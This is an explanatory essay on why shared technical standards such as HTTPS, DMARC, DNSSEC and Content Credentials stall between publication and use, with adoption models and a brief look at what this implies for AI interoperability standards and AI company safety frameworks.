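# Why shared technical standards stall between publication and use, and what that predicts for AI safety frameworks and AI interoperability standards

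## From a published specification to a working standard

A technical standard is a published description of how products should do a task so that products from different makers work together. Many standards stall even after large companies agree to them, and years after publication, the people they were supposed to help still don't benefit.

The labelling of AI-generated images is a current example. When someone makes a picture with Google's Gemini, Google attaches a signed record to the file stating that an AI system produced it. The record follows a standard named Content Credentials, and Pinterest runs software that reads such records. Indicator's audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested five platforms that had all promised to label synthetic content. Its Gemini pictures, posted on Pinterest in early 2026, still appeared there without an AI label. The press-industry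 standards body IPTC says in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that this happened because Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software can read OpenAI's simpler records but not Google's more complex ones.

### Who writes standards, and why nobody has to follow them

A standard that several companies share begins as a specification, a text that describes how the standard works. Many of the internet's specifications come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers who work largely through mailing lists and publish their results as numbered documents called RFCs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web and describes its method as consensus among member organisations, staff and the public (W3C, 2023).

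Companies also form coalitions around a single problem. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project of the non-profit Joint Development Foundation, publishes the Content Credentials standard, and its *About* page lists promoting worldwide adoption among its tasks. In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok, previously a general member, had joined its steering committee. A company can be on the committee without using the standard throughout its own products. Meta is also on the committee but, according to Indicator, does not seem to add Content Credentials to the images and videos that people make with its meta.ai tool.

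Documents called standards can have very different amounts of proof behind them. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, describes two grades. A Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, while an Internet Standard needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other, widespread deployment and a record of successful operation. So the IETF can approve a specification that nobody has implemented. W3C requires more before final approval. The plan for its *HTML5.3*, quoting W3C's 2015 rules, required the text to be clear, complete and relevant enough that independent, interoperable implementations of every feature would follow. W3C (2025) has since removed one step before final approval but kept the qualifications.

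None of these bodies can make anyone comply. In August 2012 the leaders of the IETF, W3C and three related organisations signed a statement of principles, one of which is that adoption is voluntary and the market determines success. *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the statement. Newcomers to the IETF sometimes expect a penalty for companies that ignore an RFC, and participants have a stock reply that there are no standards police. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from that reply, but the joke is older. *Establishing the Protocol Police* (Grover, 2021) is a mock RFC that sets up such a force.

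Nottingham thinks it is good that adoption is voluntary. If approval by a standards body bound the whole internet, companies and governments would fight much harder to influence the text, and the drafters would have to get everything right the first time. Voluntary adoption lets a poor specification fail without doing much harm.

But a voluntary standard can be close to compulsory in practice. Anyone who runs a website, for example, has to serve pages that browsers can read. Browsers, mailbox providers and social platforms are relying parties, meaning that they read a signal and act on it. A relying party is a gatekeeper if it is so large that others must meet its conditions to reach their audience. Gatekeepers and governments can both turn a voluntary specification into a mandate, which is a requirement with a penalty for failing to adopt it. Nottingham describes a milder legal route, in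 which the specification stays voluntary but a company that conforms to it has ready evidence that it meets a legal duty.

How often specifications catch on without such pressure depends on how success is defined. Nottingham estimates that hundreds fail for every HTTP or TCP, the protocols that carry the web. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) uses 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 that experts had already classified as successfully deployed or not. A rule that always guesses "deployed" has an F1 score of 0.757 on that set. The score for such a rule equals 2p/(1+p), where p is the share of RFCs deployed, so about 61% were deployed. A smaller study from the RFC Editor, which publishes the series, examined twenty randomly chosen RFCs from 2018, which had taken an average of three years and four months to produce. It rated deployment high for three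 and medium for six; three more had a single deployment, and for four the author could not tell. The study's citation and web counts date from 2019 and 2020, so those RFCs had had little time to spread.

### The stages of adoption

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) suggests allowing an average protocol five to ten years before calling it a failure. It distinguishes three signs of failure: no mainstream product implements the protocol; products implement it, but nobody installs them or turns the feature on; or the protocol is running, but no application uses it. Standards meant to protect people need finer distinctions, because a second party has to check the signal and then act on it.

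| Stage | What has happened | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The text is public and stable | The document itself |
| Working code | Someone has built what the text describes | Independent programs that work with each other |
| Support in products | Products in ordinary use include the feature | Tests of shipped versions; a maker's announcement is weaker |
| On by default | The feature runs unless the user turns it off | The behaviour of a fresh installation with untouched settings |
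| Checked | The relying party reads the signal | Its logs, or its response to test items with valid, broken and missing signals |
| Acted on | The result changes what the relying party does | Different treatment of items that pass and items that fail |
| Reaches the user | The person sees the label, or the attack fails | An audit from the user's side, or a measured fall in the harm |

A standard is deployed when it runs in real products, which must both support it and have it turned on. End-to-end adoption also requires every party in the chain to do its part and the user to get the intended benefit. For several of the stages, the best evidence is a conformance test, in which someone other than the maker checks that a product does what the specification describes.

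The order of these stages varies more than a table suggests. Code is often written before the official text. Thaler and Aboba point out that many successful protocols began outside the standards bodies, which adopted them only after they had spread. SSH, the usual tool for logging in to a remote computer securely, had no open specification at first.

The late stages are the easiest to confuse with one another. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use the data internally without showing it to users. Such a platform may, for example, use the data to rank or filter posts. A standard can also complete every stage except protecting its users. Thaler and Aboba class WEP, an encryption scheme used in early Wi-Fi networks, as a success because it met a need, any network could install it alone, and it spread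 widely. But WEP misused its cipher and left its users open to attack. A survey of how many networks had WEP switched on would have shown high adoption without revealing this weakness.

An adoption figure therefore means little until someone names the stage it measures. In February 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. A few months earlier Indicator had found correct AI labels on 169 of 516 test posts. Both numbers can be right, because C2PA counted organisations, so that a camera maker counts the same as a small app, while Indicator counted posts on which a viewer would see a label. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, and a press release that quotes only the C2PA figure leaves out the stage that matters to the viewer.

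### Three things that "stalled" can mean

Sometimes few parties adopt a standard at all, as with multicast between networks, one of Thaler and Aboba's case studies. Multicast lets a broadcaster send one copy of a video stream, which routers duplicate for thousands of viewers. It needed support from every router between the sender and each receiver, and the companies that might have used it mostly sent separate copies instead. McQuistin and colleagues found the same tendency in their larger set. RFCs that required changes only at the two ends of a connection were more likely to be deployed, while those that might need changes across the whole internet were less likely. This is a correlation in a subset of 155 documents, though it fits what engineers report.

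In other cases many parties adopt a standard but little changes. This is nominal compliance, where a company meets the letter of a requirement in a way that gives little or no protection. For example, the email standard DMARC lets a domain owner publish an instruction for handling mail that fails a check, and one permitted instruction, p=none, is to take no action. A domain with that setting still counts as an adopter in any tally of published records. A careful owner may start with p=none because it can bring reports about who sends mail in the domain's name, but compliance is nominal if the owner never moves to a stricter setting.

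A standard can also fail at a single step even when many companies have adopted it in good faith, as happened with the Gemini pictures on Pinterest. The risk grows with the number of steps. Suppose that a label must survive five steps (creation, editing, upload, reading, display) and that each step independently preserves it 90% of the time. Then only about 59% of images (0.9⁵) would arrive with a label, even though every company in the chain could truthfully report a 90% success rate.

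These failures need different measurements and different remedies. Counting adopters detects non-adoption, but nominal compliance can be found only by reading the settings, and a broken link only by sending a test item through the whole chain. Recruiting more members does not fix a version mismatch, and a legal requirement to adopt may just turn non-adopters into nominal adopters.

### Three standards and two AI subjects

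HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The original web protocol, HTTP, sent everything unencrypted, including passwords. HTTPS also requires the site to present a certificate, a signed statement from a recognised authority that the site controls its domain name. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and for many years it protected mainly payment and login pages. It now covers most browsing. The relying party is the browser, which can warn the visitor or refuse to connect, and a handful of companies make nearly all the browsers in use.

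Email's basic protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, and three standards together address this weakness. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending system adds a digital signature that the receiver can verify. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain shown in the "From" line, and it lets the owner publish a policy for mail that fails. With an enforcing policy, the owner asks receivers to quarantine or reject that mail. The relying parties are mailbox providers, and the largest, such as Google, are gatekeepers for anyone who sends mail in bulk.

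Content Credentials, the newest of the three, attach a signed record called a manifest to a media file. The manifest shows where the file came from and how it has been edited. Cameras, editing programs and AI generators can all create one. Its value to the public depends on the software that handles the file afterwards, especially the social platforms where most people see the file.

AI interoperability standards let AI systems from different makers work with each other and with other software. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets AI agents find one another and hand over tasks. Both have a similar purpose to the older internet protocols and the same security problem, since a product can support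 the connection but neglect the safeguards around it.

Safety frameworks fit this pattern less closely. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. A framework resembles a specification in that the company must still put the tests and safeguards it describes into practice, and may do so fully, nominally or not at all. But a browser can reject a website with a faulty certificate within milliseconds, whereas no software refuses to connect to a model because its maker skipped an evaluation. Only a government, an outside evaluator or a large customer could be the relying party for a safety framework, and each depends heavily on what the company lets it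 see.

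## Why a useful standard can go unadopted

A signature on an email protects people only if someone checks it. The benefit of adopting a standard like this depends on how many others have adopted it, so it can fail to spread even though everyone would be better off if everyone used it.

### Critical mass

Suppose that a party gets a benefit b from adopting a standard even if nobody else does, and pays a cost c. It also gets a benefit that grows in proportion to x, the share of other parties that have adopted, and reaches v when all of them have. It adopts when

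b + v·x ≥ c

The two sides are equal at x* = (c − b)/v, the critical mass. Once the share of adopters exceeds x*, the next party gets a net benefit from joining, even without outside help.

With b = 2, v = 20 and c = 10, the critical mass is (10 − 2)/20 = 0.4, or 40% of the parties. The first adopter pays 10 for a benefit of 2. When 30% have adopted, a newcomer gets a benefit of 2 + 6 = 8, for a net loss of 2. At 50%, the benefit is 12, for a net gain of 2. Universal adoption would leave every party 12 better off, but no party gains by adopting first.

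If the cost falls to 2, the critical mass x* drops to zero and the first party breaks even alone. A penalty of 8 for staying out has the same effect, because the condition becomes b + 8 + v·x ≥ c. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, cut the cost by giving websites free certificates, and large mailbox providers impose a penalty through their rules for bulk senders. Smaller changes may achieve nothing by themselves. At a cost of 6, the critical mass is still 0.2, so nobody moves first, although a smaller group than before could start adoption by acting together.

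Real parties also differ in how much they would gain by adopting alone. Suppose ten firms have the same v and c, and each adopter adds 2 to the next firm's benefit. Their stand-alone benefits are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and zero for the other five. The firm with a benefit of 10 adopts first, which makes adoption worthwhile for the next firm, and so on until all ten have adopted. But if the second firm's benefit is 7 instead of 8, adoption stops after the first firm. A survey of average enthusiasm would barely detect this change, because the average benefit falls only from 3 to 2.9.

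### Waiting for others to switch

The condition assumes that each party looks only at who has adopted so far. Companies also look ahead, which can change the result. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether an industry can get trapped in an inferior standard. They found that it cannot if firms have identical preferences and complete information. The last firm to decide would adopt the better standard if all the others had. The firm before it can foresee this, so it would adopt too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first firm adopts because it expects the rest to follow.

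Two companies might manage this reasoning, but several million domain owners could not, since each would have to know what the others want and trust them all to think the same way. Farrell and Saloner found that when information is incomplete, firms can show "excess inertia", keeping the old standard although a joint switch would benefit them. Each of two firms may be willing to switch if the other goes first, but afraid to go first itself. Talking does not always help, because neither can be sure of the other's preferences.

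A slow transition creates a different problem, which can arise even when firms know each other's preferences. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. Lecture notes from Academia Sinica (2016) describe the version of the model with no new users. Firms get chances to switch at random times, and each can take a chance or wait for the next. The new technology is better, so once one firm has switched, the other will follow when it can.

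Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year while they share the old standard and would each earn 13 if they shared the new one, but a firm alone on the new standard earns only 4. The first firm to switch earns 6 a year less than before until the other follows, and 3 a year more than before after that. At a discount rate of 10% a year, switching first is worth more than never switching only if the other firm's chance to follow comes after an average of less than five years.

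The firm left behind also loses money during the wait, and the leader has no reason to count that loss. This can make firms too eager to switch, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". In the example, the leader is too reluctant if the firm left behind loses less than 6 a year, and too eager if it loses more. So slow adoption alone does not prove that an industry has made a mistake.

Expectations matter in these models, so an announcement can change the outcome. According to the Academia Sinica notes, when a company announces a new technology early, some users wait for it, which leaves the old network smaller and gives the new one more users at launch. In some cases the announcement is the difference between nobody adopting the technology and everyone adopting it, though society may end up worse off. *Migration Between Platforms* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2017) uses a later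 model in which users get random chances to switch. When their preferences differ, some may delay switching or never switch.

Spulber, however, argues in *Unlocking Technology* that consumers coordinate well enough to avoid such traps, that firms make their products work together when this is efficient, and that lock-in is rare. The argument is most convincing where a seller can charge the people who benefit. Protective standards often lack such a seller. If a bank signs its email, for example, much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have fallen for a forgery, and the bank cannot charge them.

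### The extra difficulty with security

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) adapted the economics of networks to security. Its main case was DNSSEC. The domain name system turns names such as example.com into network addresses, and DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let software detect forged answers.

Their general model allows each user a different cost and lets the benefit depend on exactly who else has joined. For their graphs, they assumed that everyone gets the same benefit, which depends only on the share of users who have adopted. They used a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, because they expected early members to add more to a network than late ones. This curve gives a lower critical mass than a straight line between the same endpoints. They also assumed that costs stay fixed, that users can adopt instantly,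 and that waiting carries no penalty. The last two assumptions remove the forward-looking reasoning in Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model. Users can wait to see what others do instead of guessing, so adoption stalls more easily.

Authentication, which lets a receiver verify who sent a message, has a further problem. Suppose Bob, whose software checks signatures, receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Bob cannot tell which is the case, so he must either accept unsigned mail, which makes the signatures nearly useless, or reject it and lose genuine mail from everyone who has not adopted them.

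Suppose a receiver gains 5 units of benefit from blocking forgeries and loses 1 to the work of checking signatures. Suppose also that it would lose 40 if it rejected all genuine mail, and that this loss is proportional to the share of genuine mail that is unsigned. Rejecting unsigned mail then breaks even only once 90% of genuine mail is signed, because the loss from the unsigned 10% (40 × 0.1 = 4) equals the net gain from blocking forgeries (5 − 1 = 4).

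Ozment and Schechter proposed that each sender that adopts email signing publish a trustworthy statement that it has done so. A recipient can then reject unsigned mail from those senders and accept it from the rest, without waiting for nearly everyone to adopt. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would carry these statements securely. DMARC's published policies do a similar job for email.

They also listed six ways to get adoption started, each of which changes a different part of the condition.

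| Method | What it changes | Example in Ozment and Schechter |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Adds a penalty for every party that stays out | None for DNSSEC, since the US government had no power to impose it abroad |
| Partial mandate | Forces enough parties in to reach x* | Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS |
| Bundling | Raises b by adding something useful | The encryption standard IPsec came as part of IPv6 |
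| Adoption within an organisation | Puts most of the benefit inside one group that can decide as a unit | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | Moves several parties past x* together | A financial-industry consortium could organise early adopters |
| Subsidy | Lowers c | The US Department of Homeland Security funded free DNSSEC software |

A method of promoting a standard can succeed with the groups it targets and still not lead to general adoption. The card companies' rule spread HTTPS among merchants and banks, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates on the web, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone. Certificates cost from $20 to almost $1,000, and most sites didn't have to meet a card company's requirements. IPsec became common in the private networks that companies use to connect staff to their own servers. Those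 networks gave outsiders no benefit from adopting it, so it spread little further. SSH did better because it was mainly for logging in to an organisation's own servers, where one administrator could require it.

A mandated standard can also benefit a group as a whole while leaving some members worse off. Ozment and Schechter conclude that whoever imposes such a standard must either compensate those members or face their resistance. The easiest way to resist is often to comply in name only.

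### When two sides must move

When an email standard uses signatures, senders sign messages and mailbox providers check them. Let s be the share of senders who sign, and r the share of mailboxes whose provider checks. Suppose a sender loses 4 by signing and gains 10·r, while a provider loses 3 by checking and gains 10·s. Senders will sign once r passes 0.4, and providers will check once s passes 0.3. If both shares start at zero, neither side gains by moving first, even though full adoption would leave each sender 6 better off and each provider 7 better off.

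Only one side needs a push, and starting with receivers can mean persuading far fewer parties. If one provider holds 40% of all mailboxes, its decision to check brings r to 0.4 and makes signing worthwhile for every sender. Starting with senders would mean persuading 30% of them, perhaps millions of domain owners. Much of a gatekeeper's power comes from this difference. The gatekeeper still needs a reason to spend 3 before there are any signatures to check, such as complaints about forged mail or fear of regulation.

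DNSSEC depends on domain owners signing their records and on users having software that checks them. Ozment and Schechter compare these two groups to video rental shops and owners of video recorders. People could use a video recorder to record television programmes before there was a rental shop nearby, but a DNSSEC signature gives the domain's owner almost nothing until other people's software checks it.

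Adopting a standard can even do harm. *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy*, from the security company Qrator Labs, points out that a domain with an invalid signature is less available than one with no signature, because software that checks signatures will refuse to connect. The expected harm from such mistakes can make b negative. In the first example, changing b from 2 to −2 raises the critical mass from 40% to 60%.

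### Chains

Some standards need many parties to act in sequence, like the label that had to survive five steps. If each step works 80% of the time instead of 90%, independently of the others, the protection arrives in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Making one step perfect raises this only to 41%. For the protection to arrive in 90% of cases, every step would have to work about 98% of the time.

This weakens each party's incentive to improve. Whoever runs the fifth link can benefit the user only in the 41% of cases where the other four work. If each of those four worked half the time, the figure would be about 6%, and a company that repaired its own link would see almost no result. It could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

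Multiplying the success rates is valid only if failures are independent, and they often are not. Five links that each succeed on 80% of items can deliver anything from 0% to 80% of them. They deliver 80% if all five fail on the same items, as might happen when one company's software runs the whole chain, and nothing if each fails on a different 20%. Version mismatches also break independence. Pinterest's chance of reading a manifest depended on whether Google or OpenAI had written it, so an average success rate for its software would have been wrong for both.

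DNSSEC depends on both the servers that provide signed domain records and the resolvers, the software that looks up addresses for users and checks the signatures. One expired signature or weak key on the server side can undermine many domains, and a faulty resolver that fails to notice bad signatures can make all the work on the servers useless (Chung and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2017).

Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) had a similar problem, but its supporters found a way to get servers to adopt it. ECN lets a router mark data packets when a connection is congested, so that the sender can slow down before packets are lost. The sender, the receiver and the routers that do the marking must all support it. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, recounts what happened after the IETF standardised ECN in 2001. Some home routers crashed when they received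 ECN packets, firewalls began to strip out the markings or drop the packets, and deployment stalled. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN by default when the other side requested it, but did not request it themselves. This carried almost no risk. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, although the servers' owners had gained very little.

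The default removed one obstacle to adoption, but it did not make routers mark packets. In 2017, Thaler could report only a hope that enough clients and servers would give network operators a reason to turn marking on.

### What engineers recommend

Engineers reached similar conclusions from experience. Thaler and Aboba say a protocol's early success depends most on whether it fills a real need and whether early adopters benefit before the rest of the internet adopts it. For every organisation that has to change, the benefits should outweigh the burdens, which can include retraining, new hardware or damage to a business model. Ideally, those who do the work gain the most.

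Multicast failed this test because applications got most of the benefit, while network operators had to upgrade and manage routers. Many operators also charged by the amount of data sent, so multicast could reduce their income by letting customers send less. Network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one internet address, passed easily. A household or company could install it without asking anyone and benefit the same day, even though it disrupted some applications.

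Technical quality had limited influence on whether a protocol was adopted. Thaler and Aboba judge that IPX, a networking protocol of the same era as IPv4, arguably had the better initial design, but IPv4 had freely available code and won. They add that many successful protocols would not pass IETF review today. Good design and security seemed to matter mainly once a protocol was popular enough to attract attackers.

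Thaler's 2017 document turns these findings into advice for replacing one protocol with another. Transition is easiest when those who bear the costs also get the benefits, and when a party gains even if it switches alone. If the benefits exceed the costs only after many others have switched, each party has an incentive to wait. A good plan explains every party's incentives, sets criteria for each phase, measures progress and prepares for failure. It also accounts for what people already use and includes outreach to those who have never heard of the IETF. Thaler warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis of incentives.

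In 1995 the IETF published IPv6 to replace IPv4, which was running out of addresses. But everyone already had IPv4, so a website or internet provider that added IPv6 reached nobody new. NAT also made it easier to wait by stretching the supply of IPv4 addresses. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, but Thaler reports that few of these measures were strong enough to matter. Under the adoption condition, a penalty or subsidy smaller than c − b still leaves the first adopter with a loss.

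Coordination helped more. Each company feared that if turning on IPv6 broke some customers' connections, those customers would leave for a competitor. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, arranged for competitors to turn it on together for one day, with a plan to switch it off afterwards. The test went smoothly enough that some participants left it on. A later event asked websites to enable IPv6 permanently and large internet providers to enable it for at least 1% of their users. Deployment rose, but the shortage of IPv4 addresses was also getting worse, so the rise can't be attributed to the events alone.

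### The problem of hindsight

Reasons for a failure are easy to find after it has happened. Thaler and Aboba drew their factors from eight case studies whose outcomes they already knew. They call the selection "sufficient to justify the conclusions", a phrase Thaler reuses in 2017. They also acknowledge that some success factors can be present in failed designs and missing from successful ones. IPv4 lacked one of the two most important factors because it could not spread gradually. Thaler and Aboba explain this exception by noting that the internet was then small enough for everyone to switch on the same day. Their explanation is reasonable, but a list that allows such exceptions can fit almost any history.

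Judgements about value are especially open to hindsight bias. Someone who knows that NAT spread and multicast did not can easily rate NAT's net value as positive and multicast's as unclear.

Forecasts made before the outcome was known are a fairer test. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter predicted that partial mandates, bundling and subsidies together would bring DNSSEC into wide use among those who would benefit, though they were unsure how fast. According to Qrator Labs, DNSSEC use had still not reached the necessary level after 28 years, although it was growing in some regions.

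The forecast was too optimistic, and part of the reason was visible in 2006. Ozment and Schechter wanted to bundle DNSSEC with SPF and DKIM, but they noted that both give significant protection without it, so domain owners could adopt those two and leave DNSSEC out. Someone could make the model fit this failure by lowering b or raising c after the event, which is the problem raised in the objection. Without measured values for b, v and c, the condition cannot be used to predict whether a standard will reach critical mass, let alone when.

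Some of the causes are easier to observe in advance, such as who bears the burden, who benefits, how many organisations must act and whether any one of them gains by acting alone. Three years before Thaler and Aboba's list, a message on the mailing list of NANOG (2005), a group of network operators, used these factors to explain why SSH had succeeded and DNSSEC had struggled. SSH needed cooperation only from the two ends of a connection, while DNSSEC also needed third parties such as the operators of the root and top-level domains. DNSSEC was already in trouble by then, so the explanation was partly hindsight, but nothing in the next two decades contradicted it.

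Larger samples and simulations give some further protection against selective examples and hindsight. McQuistin and colleagues found that changes confined to the two ends were more likely to be deployed, using a much broader set of protocols than eight chosen cases. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated whether internet providers would adopt different secure versions of BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes. The simulation required explicit assumptions about incentives at a time when adoption had made little progress and nobody knew which design would spread. The evidence for the structural factors is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast. There are good grounds to expect that a standard that rewards a lone adopter will spread more easily than one that needs five companies to act first, but not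 to predict the year in which it will spread.

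## HTTPS: from option to browser default

In 2015, two decades after Netscape introduced HTTPS, more than half of the pages people loaded still came over plain HTTP. HTTPS should have been one of the easier standards to adopt. Browsers and web servers had supported it for many years, so a site that turned it on protected its visitors the same day, whatever other sites did.

### How HTTPS works

A site's operator generates two linked keys. The private key stays on the server and produces digital signatures, and the public key lets anyone verify them. The operator then applies to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for which public key belongs to which domain name. The CA checks that the operator controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a file with a random code at a particular address on the site. It then signs a certificate that contains the domain name,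 the public key and an expiry date.

A browser accepts the certificate only if it trusts the CA. Operating systems and some browsers come with a root store, a list of the public keys of approved authorities. According to the magazine Increment, the lists of Apple, Google and Mozilla differ slightly, and an authority that breaks the rules can be removed. A CA usually keeps its root key offline and uses it to approve intermediate keys, which sign the certificates of individual sites. The browser therefore checks a chain of signatures from the site's certificate, through one or more intermediates, to a root on its list.

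When someone opens the site, the browser and the server begin with an exchange of messages, the handshake:

1. The browser sends the encryption methods it supports and its half of the material for a shared secret key.
2. The server chooses a method and sends its own half, its certificate and any intermediate certificates.
3. The server signs a record of the exchange with its private key. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the private key can produce this signature.
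4. The browser verifies the signature and checks that the certificate covers the domain, has not expired and leads to a trusted root.
5. Each side combines the two halves into the same secret key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out, and uses it to encrypt everything that follows.

If a check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page. If all the checks succeed, nobody on the network between the browser and the site can read the page or change it unnoticed, although an observer can still see how much data passes and often the site's name.

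HTTPS does not show that a site is honest, because a fraudster who registers a misleading domain name can get a valid certificate for it. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, the team behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, acknowledge in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that by some measures more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS.

### Two decades as an option

*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) attributes the slow spread of HTTPS to its being "an option, not a default". Every site operator had to learn that it existed, decide that visitors would benefit, judge whether the servers could handle the extra work, buy a certificate and configure the server correctly. Aertsen's master's thesis, *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (2016), similarly blames technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

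The price alone put off many small sites. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name, and $766 for one covering all its subdomains. One authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. This became a problem in 2014, when a software flaw named Heartbleed forced many sites to replace their keys.

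Installing a certificate could cost more in labour than the certificate itself. Administrators often needed over an hour, even when the authority issued the certificate immediately, and they had to repeat the work when it expired. Customers of shared hosting companies, which run many small sites on the same servers, often could not turn HTTPS on, or had to get a certificate elsewhere and upload it.

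Sites that relied on other companies had a problem with mixed content, which means items loaded over HTTP on an HTTPS page. A web page usually loads images, scripts and adverts from several servers. An attacker can tamper with any item sent over HTTP, so browsers either downgrade the page's security indicator or block the item. A newspaper that wanted to switch to HTTPS might find that one of its advertising networks served only HTTP, and would then have to drop the network, accept broken adverts or wait. In this respect HTTPS resembled the chains in which each party depends on the others.

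Operators also worried about speed, since encryption takes computing time. Aas and colleagues judged in 2019 that modern software had made this time negligible for typical uses, though Mirian and colleagues still included it among the factors an operator had to weigh.

Staying with HTTP also carried no penalty, so for a business it was safer than trying HTTPS and making a mistake. Browsers displayed unencrypted pages without a warning, but showed an alarming one if a site misconfigured HTTPS or let its certificate expire. Such mistakes were common. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which about 13% of certificates were so badly configured that some visitors could not reach the site. Before Let's Encrypt, operators let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them.

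### What changed

Between 2014 and 2018, browser makers, hosting companies and a new certificate authority changed nearly every part of this calculation.

| Date | Change | Effect on a site's decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine begins to favour HTTPS sites slightly | Adds a small benefit |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | Removes the price and much of the labour |
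| April 2016 | Chrome stops giving HTTP pages the user's location | Adds a benefit for sites that need the feature |
| 2016 | Large hosting companies turn HTTPS on for their customers | Removes the need for a decision |
| Early 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn about HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers | Adds a penalty for some sites |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every HTTP page "Not secure" | Extends the penalty to all sites |

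Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects that merged in 2013 under a new non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). One was at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the other was at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The team replaced the manual steps with a protocol named ACME, which lets a web server and a certificate authority complete the process without human action. Software on the server asks for a certificate, receives a random code and puts it where the authority can find it. The authority fetches the code, which shows that the applicant controls the domain, and issues the certificate.

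Automation and free certificates depended on each other. Let's Encrypt could give away hundreds of millions of certificates only because automation made each one cost almost nothing to issue. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it, spent about $3 million in 2018. Because the certificates were free, a hosting company could fetch them automatically for all its customers without arranging a payment for each. Let's Encrypt also made its certificates valid for only 90 days to encourage operators to automate renewal.

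A new certificate authority normally waits years for its root key to reach older devices. Let's Encrypt avoided this because an established authority, IdenTrust, signed its intermediate key, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start. By contrast, DANE, a rival way to verify a site's key for free through DNSSEC, was useful only if browsers added support for it. The IETF published DANE in 2012, but browser makers had no reason to support it while no sites used it, and in 2019 no major browser supported it.

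Hosting companies then chose HTTPS for their customers. The foundation's year-end review, quoted in Price (2016, *EFF*), attributes a sizeable part of that year's growth to very large hosts, such as France's OVH, that had made HTTPS the default. Aertsen (2017) found that three hosting providers accounted for 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. By 2019 about 200 providers could obtain the certificates automatically.

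*Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates used them in the service's first year. Counting every domain with a certificate would therefore have given almost twice the true figure for deployment.

Browser makers gave sites more reasons to switch to HTTPS by restricting some new features to secure pages, including service workers, which are scripts that let a site work offline. They also introduced the warnings in stages, because users would soon have ignored a warning that appeared on most of the web. The first warnings covered pages where an eavesdropper could steal a password. Chrome later extended them to HTTP pages where the user typed any text, and then to all HTTP pages. Governments also helped, for example through a US directive that covered web and email security.

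### How far the evidence separates the causes

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) combined data from Chrome and Firefox users with scans of websites. Among 100 popular sites outside Google, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. On a list of about a million sites, that share rose from 5% to 10% in ten months, while the share that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40%.

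Most desktop browsing already used HTTPS by then, even though only a tenth of the million sites did so by default, because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. The share of page loads that are secure also depends on how people browse. If someone opens nine HTTP search results in new tabs from a single HTTPS page of Google results, only 10% of their page loads are secure. If they view the same nine results in one window, returning to Google after each, the figure is about 50%.

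Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to public demand and features available only over HTTPS, and growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them. It does not compare similar sites that were subject to one influence and not another, and many of the influences began at about the same time.

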